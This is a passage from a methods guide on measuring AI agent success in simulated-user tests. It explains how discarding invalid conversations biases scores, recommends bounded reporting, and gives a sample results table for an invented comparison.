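Suppose systems A and B both succeed in half their conversations, and all of A's conversations pass the validity filter. B's misunderstandings confuse the simulated user, so only 50% of its failures pass, compared with 90% of its successes. B's reported success rate is then 0.45/0.70, or 64%, while A's is 50%. Rerunning the discarded conversations doesn't help, because the replacements go through the same filter.

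The share of valid conversations can vary widely between systems. In Sharma and colleagues' retail tests with the impatient user, 94% of first attempts were valid for Kimi K2.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 46% for GPT-5.4 nano. They reran invalid conversations, up to 15 times per task. GPT-5.4 nano then completed 37.6% of the valid conversations, compared with 26.8% with the standard user. The impatient user probably didn't make the agent better. Discarding invalid conversations may have removed more failures than successes, but readers can't check this because the published scores leave out the discarded conversations. Chance could also explain an 11-point rise on 50 tasks.

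The bias can also run the other way, as with the few conversations that Shim and colleagues reran because the fallback never came up.

The tester should therefore report how many of each system's first attempts were invalid and calculate each system's score twice, first counting those attempts as failures and then as successes. In the invented example, B's score ranges from 45% to 75%. A's score of 50% is within that range, so the test can't rank the two systems. The person judging validity shouldn't know the system's name or whether it succeeded.

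### A table to reuse

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, each system's score, and the paired differences between systems. The table below does this for the invented test of 400 dialogues, half with same-answer edits and half with changed-answer edits, with one run per answer. The tester chose "both versions right" as the main measure in advance, and the intervals treat each dialogue as one unit.

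For a live test, the tester would replace the two kinds of edit with the kinds of user, state the number of runs, and add the range of scores to the last row. For more than two systems, the table needs one difference column per pair and a correction for the number of pairs.

| Measure | A | B | A − B in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version right | 75.0% | 72.5% | +2.5 (−1.6 to +6.6) |
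| Altered version right | 67.5% | 64.0% | +3.5 (−0.8 to +7.8) |
| **Both versions right** | 62.0% | 57.0% | +5.0 (+0.8 to +9.2) |
| Both right, same-answer edits | 65.0% | 64.0% | +1.0 (−5.0 to +7.0) |
| Both right, changed-answer edits | 59.0% | 50.0% | +9.0 (+3.1 to +14.9) |
| Conditional loss | 17.3% | 21.4% | −4.0 (−9.3 to +1.2) |
| Conversations discarded | 0 | 0 | None |
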